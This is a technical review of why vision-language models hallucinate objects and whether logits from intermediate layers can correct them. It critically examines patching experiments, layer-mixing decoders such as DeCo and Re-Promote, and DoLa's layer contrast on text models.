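Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence in both groups, while feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that can override it. Ten wrong answers are a very small sample for a claim about where priors come from, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

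The way the contributions are calculated also limits what the table can show. Each measurement starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions add up to the total change in the correct answer's margin from the first layer to the last. That total is +2.9 when the model answered correctly and −1.2 when it answered wrongly. Since the model ended up preferring the wrong answer in the second group, some steps almost had to be negative. The measurement does show that the negative steps were feed-forward steps, mostly in a narrow band of layers.

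In the 40 correct cases, however, the same band contributed +8.4, far more than attention did. The feed-forward blocks outside it must have contributed 1.7 − 8.4 = −6.7, working against answers the model got right. A negative contribution therefore does not reliably indicate a harmful prior. Layers 16 to 22 seem to largely determine which answer the model gives, whether it is right or wrong.

The source of the wrong push is also unresolved. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* found in 15 model variants that attention mainly rearranges existing information, while feed-forward blocks add new features. So attention could deliver evidence about a motorcycle, and a feed-forward block could turn it into support for "yes" to a question about a bicycle. The logit lens would attribute the error to the feed-forward block because the error first shows up as a word there. Comparing results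 with and without the image would help distinguish this case from a language prior, but the 50-question analysis doesn't include that comparison.

FADE tests the explanation by weakening the output of one feed-forward block. If h̃ is the hidden state after attention, the layer passes on

h̃ + (1 − α) × FFN(h̃),

where FFN is the feed-forward step and α sets how much of it to remove. With α = 0.5 on LLaVA-1.5, intervening at layer 18 raised the average POPE F1 from 85.97 to 86.22. Layers 17, 19, 20 and 22 are in the supposedly critical band, but weakening any of them lowered the score. Layer 14 is outside the band and helped almost as much as layer 18, with 86.20.

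The caption results fit the explanation even less well. Removing the whole feed-forward output at layer 18, the largest source of wrong pushes in the table, increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8 to 54.0 percent. Removing it at any layer from 11 to 19 made this score worse. Removing it at layer 20 gave the best result, 46.6 percent, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 80.6 to 78.7 percent. If one band of blocks mostly wrote language priors, weakening most of its layers should reduce hallucinations. These results suggest that the same blocks do both useful and harmful work.

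### What the prediction without an image shows

The most direct way to test the language prior is to remove the image, as Wang and colleagues did in their early-exit study for DeCo. Without it, the leading hallucinated token was still a candidate in 91.05 percent of cases, but they give no comparable figure for true tokens.

The 91 percent figure can't show that hallucinated tokens fit the prior better than true ones unless we also know how often true tokens make the list. If true tokens also made it 91 percent of the time, the test would show no difference between the two. If they made it only 45 percent of the time, hallucinated tokens would be about twice as likely to fit the prior, which would support the explanation.

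A more informative test would compare the probability of the hallucinated word, such as "car", with and without the image. If the image lowers the probability but the model still outputs "car", the prior has outweighed the visual evidence. If the image raises the probability, something in the picture contributes to the error, as in the masking experiment with visible objects.

The test also can't show that the prior enters after layer 28 or that it causes the true token's late decline, because it compares the candidates only in the final output. Wang and colleagues write only that the model's built-in knowledge "may" reduce the true token's probability. In an appendix, they suggest another cause, which is that a few tokens may be unable to summarise a long sequence of image tokens. In that case, information would be lost in the summary, and less of it could be recovered from an earlier layer.

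### The decline is not smooth

Averaging over ten or more layers makes the change look more gradual than it is. In *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, Xie, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared attention to the relevant part of the image at each layer with that layer's average. This attention was high in some layers and low in others, and it differed widely even between neighbouring layers.

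Certain irrelevant image tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, received a lot of attention in most layers, whatever the question. High total attention to the image at a given layer may therefore be due only to these sinks.

Xie and colleagues use the unevenness to separate the two kinds of tokens. At each layer, they mark the image tokens whose attention exceeds a threshold. A token's score is the number of times it becomes marked after being unmarked in the previous layer. In a hypothetical case, an umbrella patch that becomes marked at layers 12, 15 and 19 would score 3, while a sink that stays marked from layer 2 onwards would score 1. The method then increases attention to the high-scoring tokens while the model generates text.

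The pattern also depends on the type of question. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocked attention between the image and individual words in the answer options, and measured the effect at each layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, the effect rose and fell repeatedly across layers for questions about the order of events, but not for questions about space or cause.

Some models add visual features again at deeper layers. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), these later features can gain influence when the main visual input is poor. There is therefore no fixed depth at which a model stops using the image, and a layer range tuned on LLaVA-1.5 may miss the useful layers in another model.

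### Attention to the image also falls as the text grows

A separate decline happens over the length of an answer. For each new word, the attention weights over all previous tokens add up to 1. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that the average weight must shrink as the sequence gets longer. With N image tokens, P prompt tokens and t words or word pieces already written, evenly spread attention would give the image a share of

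N / (N + P + t).

If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, the share going to LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would start at 94 percent with an assumed 40-token prompt, fall to 51 percent after 512 generated tokens, and reach 12 percent after 4,096. *Look on Demand* (2026) calls this effect attention dilution, since each added text token enlarges the softmax denominator. Real attention is far from even, and a model could offset the decline by concentrating more on the image as it writes.

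Measurements show that models don't fully offset this effect. Xie and colleagues found that attention to the relevant image regions gradually decreased during generation, while hallucinations became more frequent. This correlation doesn't establish that the drop in attention causes hallucinations, because later parts of a description may cover smaller or less certain objects.

Multimodal reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are especially prone to losing the influence of visual evidence. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that such models give disproportionate attention to their own reasoning and neglect the image, and used Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking to illustrate this. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) calls the decline over a chain of thought "temporal visual forgetting". In Qwen2.5-VL, Lv and colleagues found that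 the shallow layers gave much of their attention to the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input, leaving less for the image. Attention to the image then fell further with each reasoning step.

*Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines depth and length together. Throughout the layers, the models tested paid less attention to the image when reasoning than when answering directly. Within the reasoning text, hallucinated and well-grounded tokens differed most at layers 11 to 20, where attention to the image was weaker and more scattered for hallucinated tokens. This resembles the mid-layer gap in the VEGD analysis, although the tasks differ.

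Over 70 percent of the errors came directly after a transition word, such as "however", where the model was very uncertain about what to write next. Qian and colleagues also found that attention to the image didn't recover when the model wrote that it should check its reasoning. Asking a model to reflect may therefore produce more text without restoring its attention to the image.

Paying less attention to the image over time isn't always harmful. Once a model has written "the umbrella is blue", it can reuse that sentence without going back to the image. But *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) notes that written text can replace visual input only for the facts it states. If the model never wrote down the umbrella's colour, it still needs the image to find it. If it wrote "green" by mistake, later words may build on the error.

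### Different causes call for different corrections

Most of these explanations can be true together. Image information can move into the text positions in the middle layers, and a language prior can then outweigh it before the output. A model can also draw evidence from the wrong image region, and later feed-forward blocks can then turn that evidence into a high-confidence word. The explanations imply different things about the intermediate hidden state at the last position, which determines whether an earlier layer can help.

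DeCo depends on the explanation that the model collects the right evidence but a prior overrides it in the late layers. If so, the intermediate logits may still favour the right word, and layer mixing could restore it. Weakening the feed-forward blocks responsible for the override could also work, if anyone could identify them reliably.

If the model never attends properly to the relevant region, the intermediate state also lacks the evidence, so adding its logits won't supply it. It is better to change where the model attends. VEGD uses an attention map from layers 10 to 20 to guide attention in the last seven layers. EviAnchor gathers summaries of nine image regions in the first half of the model and directs the answer's attention to them in layers 16 to 23.

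Errors are harder to correct when the model bases its answer on the wrong object. An intermediate layer may already favour the false answer, so mixing layers or generally increasing attention to the image could strengthen that answer. VEGD's map also tends to select the misleading object when the object in the question is absent, but Li and colleagues argue that closer attention to a motorcycle, for example, gives the model the details it needs to reject "bicycle".

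When a long text has diluted attention to the image, every layer still has that same text to process, so taking logits from layer 22 instead of layer 32 doesn't shorten the distance between the image and the next word. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes remedies that do, such as reinserting the image at important points in the reasoning.

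A better benchmark score after one of these corrections doesn't prove the explanation behind the correction. For example, EviAnchor raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 76.46 to 82.16 percent, but it also adds noise to the question's hidden states and moves attention away from them. The gain could come from better access to the image, less reliance on the text, or both.

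## Does the evidence in earlier layers drive the answer?

To test whether a hidden state affects the output, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the model, because a probe only shows what can be read from the state. The usual technique is activation patching, which replaces the state with the corresponding one from another run.

Suppose a model answers "blue" when asked the colour of a blue banana in an image, and "yellow" when the banana is yellow. A researcher saves the hidden state at the last position after layer 15 of the yellow-banana run, then reruns the blue-banana image, swaps in the saved state at the same point, and lets the remaining layers compute. If the model now answers "yellow", the swapped state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "blue", the information that determined the answer reached the output by another route.

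A patch can also move the answer part of the way. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure this with a restoration score. If m is the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "blue", then

restoration = (m_patched − m_receiver) / (m_donor − m_receiver),

where the donor is the run that supplies the state and the receiver is the run that gets it. With invented margins of +4 in the donor, −4 in the receiver and −1 after the patch, the score is 3/8, although the model still answers "blue".

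A patch is informative only if it replaces some but not all positions, at a layer before the last. Patching the last position after the last layer always produces the donor's answer, because that position alone determines the next word. Patching every position at a layer does too, because no information about the blue banana is left for later layers to process.

### One position or the whole image

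In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran the banana test on nine models, with 100 recoloured objects per model. Each recoloured object's donor was the same object in its usual colour. They patched at a middle layer, such as layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5.

Replacing only the last position flipped 0 to 1 percent of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while replacing every position flipped 60 to 84 percent. Replacing only the image tokens flipped 51 to 84 percent, and replacing only the text tokens flipped 0 to 2 percent.

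A full-sequence patch would produce the donor's answer at any layer, so the full-sequence result can't show that the layers the researchers chose mediate the decision, though they take it as proof. The rate of 60 to 84 percent mostly reflects how often the model named the visible colour for the altered picture and the usual colour for the ordinary one.

The image-only patch is more informative because it left the text positions with whatever they had collected from the blue banana, and the answer usually changed anyway. The layers after the patch were therefore still taking the colour from the image tokens. This also explains why the last-position patch failed. It put a "yellow" state into a run whose image tokens still showed a blue banana, so the later layers could read blue from them again.

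In Qwen2-VL-7B, the image-only patch achieved only 70 percent of the full effect. The patch came at layer 18 of 28, and some of the colour information may already have moved into the text positions by then. The 72-billion-parameter version showed no such gap.

In these patches, the donor shows a yellow banana, so a successful patch turns a correct "blue" into "yellow". The researchers found no flips the other way in 900 patched examples and describe the effect as unidirectional, but their donors contained nothing that would push the answer toward "blue". The experiment therefore doesn't test whether evidence from a middle layer can correct an answer that has followed the language prior.

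### Which answer leads at which layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tracked two competing answers, the object's visible colour and its usual colour, through the layers of all ten of their models, using 493 recoloured objects. They applied the logit lens at the last position and scored each colour by the highest logit among six spellings of its name. They define the crossover as the first layer where the visible colour overtakes the usual colour and stays ahead at the next layer.

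The average crossover came between 36 and 71 percent of the way through the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it came at about layer 13 or 14, and the visible colour still led at the final layer in 91 percent of examples. In InternVL2-8B it came at about layer 21 of 32, and the visible colour led at the final layer in only 58 percent of examples.

With recoloured objects, the usual colour tends to lead in early layers before the visible colour overtakes it. This is nearly the opposite of the umbrella example, in which the correct word led until the wrong one overtook it near the end. Adding the logits of a layer before the crossover would therefore favour "yellow", the usual colour. The averages combine successes and failures, so they don't show how often "blue" led at some layer before losing to "yellow".

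The researchers then asked whether the failures began with weak visual information. For each object, they measured, three quarters of the way to the crossover, the distance between the hidden states produced by the altered and the ordinary picture. A larger distance means the model distinguishes the two pictures more strongly. The average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that in failures, and the difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models. Across all primary models, the distance predicted success hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.528.

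LLaVA-1.5-7B, which much of the work on layer correction relies on, is an exception. Its states differed 20 percent more in successes than in failures, a statistically significant gap, although there were only 33 failures. The distance also includes differences between the states that are unrelated to colour.

Trained probes partly address that problem. Using a layer only a tenth of the way up, they predicted the visual attribute with an AUROC above 0.86 in every primary model, and their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. In LLaVA-NeXT, though, average confidence was about 0.52 in both groups. This is better evidence that the groups are alike at that depth than that both contain strong visual evidence.

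The logit gap between the two colours at the final layer did predict success, with a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This is close to a restatement of the outcome, since the model chooses the visible colour over the other exactly when that gap is positive.

The layer where an answer becomes visible was also a poor place to change it. The researchers took the average difference between states for altered and ordinary pictures and added it to every position. In InternVL2, this raised accuracy by 3.4 points at layer 3, had no effect on it at layer 19, and raised it by 0.3 points at layer 26.

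### When the last position begins to matter

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used patches in the direction relevant to correcting errors. The study used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the unedited pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the unedited picture correctly, it gave the same answer after the edit.

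Researchers trained a probe at each layer to choose among the counts from 1 to 9, using the hidden state at the last position. They considered only layers where the probe was over 90 percent accurate on held-out pictures. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, the probe at an intermediate layer had often given the true count a probability above 50 percent before the usual count permanently overtook it. This happened in 49.8 percent of such errors in the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model.

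To test whether the evidence in earlier layers influences the answer, the researchers took the last-position state from the run on the edited picture and inserted it into the run on the ordinary picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this shifted the logit of the edited picture's count relative to that of the usual count. The patch had little effect in the middle layers. The average shift was 0.067 just before layer 27 of 36 (counted from zero), 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 at the last layer.

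Patching the last layer reproduces the logits for the edited picture exactly, so the shift there, 0.301, is the maximum possible effect. At layer 27, the effect rises from about 22 to 74 percent of that maximum. Even the maximum shift multiplies the odds of the edited count against the usual one by only about 1.35, which fits a model that mostly fails to react to the edit.

Nearly all of the jump came from the attention step of layer 27, while the feed-forward step added nothing measurable. Since attention brings in information from other positions, much of the information that affects the answer seems to reach the last position only at that layer. The middle-layer state at the last position already contained a readable count, but it had little effect on the output. The researchers ran this causal test only on the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and in LLaVA-1.6,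 they found a similar late pattern in correlations between the probes and the output.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on such picture pairs, which raised its accuracy on the analysed subset from 11.6 to 65.2 percent. They then replaced layers of the original model with their fine-tuned counterparts. Replacing the last three to five layers corrected some answers, and replacing the last 14 to 20 raised accuracy the most. Replacing only the middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3 percent.

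If five new layers at the end are enough to correct an answer, the 31 original layers below them probably supplied the evidence. But the fine-tuning used pairs from the same collection, so the new layers may have learned something specific to these pictures. The researchers point out that mixing layers from two models can also create mismatches.

Lietzow and colleagues likewise found that patching the last position works in deep enough layers. They showed five models the same recoloured picture, such as a blue strawberry, with two questions, one asking for the colour "here" and the other for the colour a strawberry "usually" has. They then patched the state from one question into the run on the other.

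In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patches that carried the visible colour flipped half of the answers by layer 18 of 28, and patches that carried the usual colour did so by layer 21. In LLaVA-NeXT, the corresponding layers were 12 and 31 of 32. Both runs contained the same image, so the later layers had no conflicting image to draw on. That may be why some of these patches worked earlier than patches between different images.

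They also switched off at most 4.8 percent of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. Most of these heads were in the second half of the model. This changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that gave the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of those that gave the visible one, so the models needed these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

The result supports the idea that a prior can enter late, though mainly through attention heads rather than the feed-forward blocks that FADE targets. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only examples in which the model answered both questions as intended, so their experiment shows how a model follows its prior when prompted to, not how it does so by mistake.

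### A test that could hardly succeed

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much more negative result. Zhang collected 200 errors from each of three models on POPE's adversarial questions and applied the logit lens at the last position over a window of middle layers. The right answer was the top token at one or more of these layers in 74.5 percent of the errors from LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0 percent from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5 percent from InternVL3-8B.

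Zhang concludes that the middle-layer signal doesn't drive the answer, because patching these layers almost never corrected it. Zhang replaced the state at one position at a time (the opening marker of the input, the last image token or the last text token). The answer became correct in 0 of 50 pairs in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 at any single layer and position in InternVL3.

These results are compatible with the 60 to 84 percent flip rate for full-sequence patches, because a single position is a small part of the input. Replacing the last image token in LLaVA leaves the other 575 unchanged. Replacing the last text token at a middle layer, as in the blue-banana experiment, leaves all 576 unchanged. The opening marker comes before the image, and each token attends only to earlier ones, so the marker's state is the same whatever the picture shows and patching it can't affect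 the answer.

The choice of donors is a bigger problem. To avoid donors that simply impose their own correct answer, Zhang used only donors that the model had answered correctly and whose true answer was the opposite of the receiver's. Suppose the receiver shows a chair, but the model wrongly answers "no". The donor must then be a question that the model correctly answered "no". Zhang counts the patch as a success only if it changes the receiver's answer to "yes".

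But the donor run ended in "no". If the inserted state completely controlled the answer, the model would still answer "no", which would count as a failure. We would therefore expect no flips whether or not the state matters. The samples are also small, and even 0 successes in 50 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1 percent.

Zhang repeated the test with individual attention heads. In Qwen, none of the reported 12,600 patched runs produced a successful flip, although the listed numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs multiply to 100,800. One head in layer 20 of InternVL3 was an exception. It produced flips in 13 of 50 pairs, and in 16 of 50 in a second sample, where a neighbouring head produced none.

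That attention head evidently affects the output, but it doesn't seem to carry a "yes" or "no". Neither word was among the top five tokens when Zhang applied the model's output head to the attention head's contribution, and 96 percent of the attention head's attention was on its own position. Random noise of the same size also flipped 7 of 50 answers, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the head rather than from what the donor state contains.

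Single-head tests can also miss a real cause when several heads carry the same information, because switching off one leaves the others in place. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5 percent of those examples, switching off any single head was not enough. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* found similar redundancy in five models. Its method adds heavy noise to all the image tokens and then restores individual attention or feed-forward steps from the undisturbed run. On average, restoring a group of steps together had only 32 percent of the summed effect of restoring each one separately.

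The same study gives better evidence that specific steps contribute to errors. Scaling down the steps associated with hallucination reduced hallucinations on POPE's adversarial questions by 40 to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Scaling down the same number of randomly chosen steps did not help. Many of the harmful steps were in early layers, so an early layer can contribute to an error as well as contain evidence against it.

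### Middle layers that favour "yes"

At least in LLaVA, a tendency to favour "yes" at middle layers explains Zhang's high rates of correct answers there more simply than hidden knowledge does. Zhang reports that the right answer was the top token at some middle layer in 95 to 100 percent of the wrong "no" answers, but in fewer than 5 percent of the wrong "yes" answers. The middle layers therefore favoured "yes" in both groups, which was correct only when the object was present.

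A layer that always favoured "yes" would appear to contain the correct answers when most of the errors are wrong "no" answers. The table uses the paper's error counts to compare such a layer with Zhang's results.

| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "yes" | Errors corrected by always answering "yes" | Errors with the right answer at a middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 148 | 52 | 74% | 74.5% |
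| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 158 | 42 | 79% | 91.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 84 | 116 | 42% | 68.5% |

In LLaVA, a constant "yes" accounts for nearly all of the result. It doesn't in Qwen and InternVL3, whose counts also contradict the figure of under 5 percent. For Qwen, 91.0 percent of 200 errors is 182, of which at most 158 can be wrong "no" answers. So at least 24 of the 42 wrong "yes" answers (57 percent) must have had "no" as the top token at some middle layer. InternVL3's counts differ between two analyses in the paper, but they imply a share of 14 to 50 percent.

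The additional cases still don't prove that the middle layers of these models contain better evidence than the final layer. When a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any layer whose answer differs from the final layer's must be correct, whatever caused the difference, because there is only one other answer. A layer that gave random answers would be right on half of the errors. Zhang's criterion is even easier to meet, because only one layer in a window of 12 to 21 layers has to give the correct answer.

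Zhou and colleagues' counting task is less exposed to this problem. A probe that chooses among nine counts can disagree with the final answer and still be wrong, so finding the true count in about half of the errors is harder to explain by chance. However, that result still includes cases where the evidence appears at only one of several layers.

### Adding the middle layer back

Zhang also tried to correct LLaVA's errors with a simple form of layer mixing called Re-Promote, which uses layer 12:

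corrected logits = final logits + α × layer-12 logits.

With α = 1, this corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers for which a middle layer had favoured "yes", but none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. With α = 2, it corrected all 142 and still none of the 51.

A fixed bonus for "yes" would produce this pattern. Re-Promote also corrected 6 of 7 wrong "no" answers for which no middle layer had favoured "yes", so it didn't depend on the signal it was meant to restore. A prompt telling Qwen to say yes when in doubt had a similarly one-sided effect, correcting 31 of 158 wrong "no" answers and none of 42 wrong "yes" answers.

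For visual hallucination, the 51 failures matter more than the 122 corrections, because only a wrong "yes" affirms an object that isn't there.

Zhang sorted the errors using the true answers, which a decoder doesn't have, and then applied the method. Zhang doesn't claim a better overall score, and reports that applying a single correction to the whole benchmark doesn't raise net accuracy.

### What a decoder needs from an earlier layer

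Layer mixing could still help even if a sound patching test showed no effect. Patching tests whether the later layers use a state, whereas layer mixing bypasses those layers and can use evidence that they don't. An earlier layer that was right more often than the final layer would therefore be useful even if it had no causal influence on the normal output.

The earlier layer doesn't even have to be more accurate overall, provided it is right in the cases where it changes the answer. On yes-or-no questions, more than half of the answers that the correction changes must have been wrong before. If ε is the model's error rate, r the share of errors that the correction repairs, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks, accuracy improves only when

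r × ε > b × (1 − ε).

Studies that look only at errors measure r and leave b unknown. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) provides a case where both are known. LLaVA's vocabulary has several versions of "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalization and in whether they start with a space. The paper compares the model's actual answers with an alternative reading based on the logits of two versions that the model never wrote in 9,000 questions. This reading comes from the final layer, but the calculation is the same for an earlier one.

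The alternative reading lowered accuracy on the 3,000 adversarial questions from 83.1 to 69.9 percent. It corrected 264 of the model's 326 wrong "no" answers, or 81 percent, but it also changed 660 of the 1,318 correct "no" answers to "yes". It left every "yes" unchanged.

If Re-Promote corrected 85.9 percent of the 326 wrong "no" answers in the same counts, it would fix 280. To improve accuracy, it would have to overturn fewer than 280 of the 1,318 correct ones, or about 21 percent. This is only an illustration, because Zhang used a different sample of questions and ran the model at higher numerical precision. Correct answers may also be harder to overturn, since their margin in the final layer is often larger.

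The available evidence on correct answers doesn't favour layer 12, which Re-Promote uses. In the margins that Mann and colleagues measured, LLaVA's correct answer hardly stood out in the range that includes this layer. For questions that LLaVA answered correctly, Zhang found the right answer among the lens's top five tokens 57.7 percent of the time at layer 18 and 98.5 percent at layer 19. If a decoder in LLaVA can rely on an earlier layer for such questions, that layer is more likely to be 19 or later. Most of the range where DeCo's early-exit study found true words is also in these layers.

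To reduce errors overall, a correction must damage a smaller share of correct output in captions than on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR score of 7.8 percent on AMBER, so its captions mentioned about 12 correct objects for every hallucinated one. A correction that repaired half of the hallucinated objects would reduce the number of errors only if it spoiled fewer than about 4 percent of the correct ones. It would also have to replace each hallucinated word with a correct one, whereas flipping a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right.

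## Can layer contrast from text models reduce visual hallucination?

Layer contrast subtracts an earlier layer's logits, whereas DeCo and Re-Promote add them. Chuang and colleagues designed the best-known layer-contrast method, DoLa, in 2023 to make text models state fewer falsehoods about the world, such as wrong dates. DoLa adapts contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model's predictions from a large model's. It uses an earlier layer in place of the small model, so it needs only one model and one run.

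DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge enters the prediction in the later layers. In an example about the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same across the layers, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later ones. The early layers already favor city names, and the later layers add information about which city is correct. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one should remove the general preference for cities and keep that information.

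### How DoLa chooses a word

DoLa repeats these steps for every token:

1. It applies the output head to a set of candidate layers. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, these are the even-numbered layers of either the lower half (0 to 14, where 0 is the word embedding) or the upper half (16 to 30). The researchers choose the half that does better on validation data.
2. It selects the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.
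3. It gives each token the score log q_final − log q_early, where q is the token's probability at each of the two layers.
4. It discards every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. This is the plausibility constraint.
5. It turns the remaining scores into probabilities with a softmax. A repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers the scores of tokens that the text already contains, because DoLa tended to repeat itself in long answers.

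DoLa measures the difference in step 2 by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/M(x)),

summed over all tokens x. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and log 2 ≈ 0.69 when they have no token in common.

Chuang and colleagues reason that if a layer's prediction differs greatly from the final one, the model must have added a lot after that layer, possibly including facts. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the difference stayed large into the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but was small from the middle layers on for words like "was" and "the".

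Without the plausibility constraint, the subtraction could favour absurd words. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a million at the early layer to one in ten thousand at the final layer scores log 100 ≈ 4.6, while a sensible word that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 scores only 0.05.

The constraint also limits what DoLa can correct. A token passes only if its final logit is within log 10 ≈ 2.3 of the highest, which means it has at least a tenth of the top token's probability. When the top token has more than about 91 percent of the probability, no other token can pass, so DoLa returns the top token whatever the early layer predicts.

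### When subtraction corrects an error

Invented logits for the umbrella example show how much depends on the choice of layer. "Umbrella" is true and "bird" is false.

| | Umbrella | Bird | Umbrella minus bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Layer 24 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Layer 8 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Final layer minus layer 8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Final layer minus layer 24 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −2.4 |

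Subtracting layer 8 corrects the error, while subtracting layer 24 makes it worse. (DoLa subtracts log-probabilities instead of logits, but within a layer the two differ by the same constant for every token, so the gaps between words don't change.)

If layers 8 and 24 are both candidates, DoLa picks the wrong one to subtract. With only these two words in the vocabulary, the probability of "umbrella" is 40 percent at the final layer, 88 percent at layer 24 and 27 percent at layer 8. DoLa chooses the layer that diverges most from the final layer, regardless of which is right. The divergence is 0.133 for layer 24 and 0.010 for layer 8, so DoLa subtracts layer 24, and the probability of "umbrella" falls from 40 to 8 percent. Subtracting layer 8 would have raised it to 65 percent.

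In the published set-up for LLaMA-7B, layers 8 and 24 are in different halves of the model, so which of them is available would depend on the validation data. But Chuang and colleagues also tested a version in which all even-numbered layers are candidates.

The example follows a general rule. Let m be the logit of the true word minus the logit of the false word at a given layer. After the subtraction,

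m_contrast = m_final − m_early.

When the final layer is wrong, m_final is negative, and the subtraction puts the true word ahead only if

m_early < m_final < 0.

For DoLa to correct an error, the early layer must favour the false word more strongly than the final layer does. The true word must also pass the plausibility constraint and beat any other remaining token. If the early layer favours the true word, m_early is positive and the subtraction always worsens the error. By the same formula, DoLa replaces a correct answer with a wrong one when the early layer favours the correct answer more strongly than the final layer does.

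DoLa thus suits errors in which the later layers made the correct answer more likely, but not likely enough to be chosen. In the real umbrella case, the correct answer became less likely in the last layers. DeCo adds an earlier layer on the assumption that this is common.

### What DoLa achieved on LLaMA

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on first-generation LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The FACTOR benchmark tests whether a model rates the true continuation of a passage above three false ones. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 58.3 to 62.0 percent on news and from 58.6 to 62.2 percent on Wikipedia text. Its accuracy also rose from 25.6 to 32.2 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Decoding with DoLa took only 1 to 8 percent longer.

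When the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share that was both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals. In the 33-billion-parameter model, "I have no comment" fell from 38.1 to 8.2 percent of answers, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. The combined score rose from 31.7 to 49.1 percent because a refusal counts as truthful but not informative. This model would have scored worse with DoLa on a hallucination benchmark that counts false statements.

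The divergence rule was not clearly the best way to choose a layer, either. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B scored 34.5 percent when layer 30 was always subtracted, compared with 32.2 percent with DoLa. But DoLa usually did better than a fixed layer on multi-step reasoning questions, and the best fixed layer changed from one sample of questions to another. In GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, DoLa lowered accuracy on FACTOR's news questions from 41.0 to 22.2 percent, worse than guessing among four options. The researchers suspect that the layers of small models don't differ enough in the knowledge they contain.

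### Little gain in most later text models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran DoLa on ten models from seven families and kept the best settings they found for each. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and on FACTOR's news questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
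| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both tests. Pythia improved on one and got worse on the other.

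Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original TruthfulQA scores were too high. Chuang and colleagues had left out the final softmax for that test, so they added up scores that weren't log-probabilities, and an answer's length can raise or lower such a total. With the softmax, layer contrast raised LLaMA-7B's score on the version with several correct answers from 41 to 52, rather than to 64.

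To see why DoLa stopped helping, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. Before that layer, m_early is close to 0, so subtracting it changes little.

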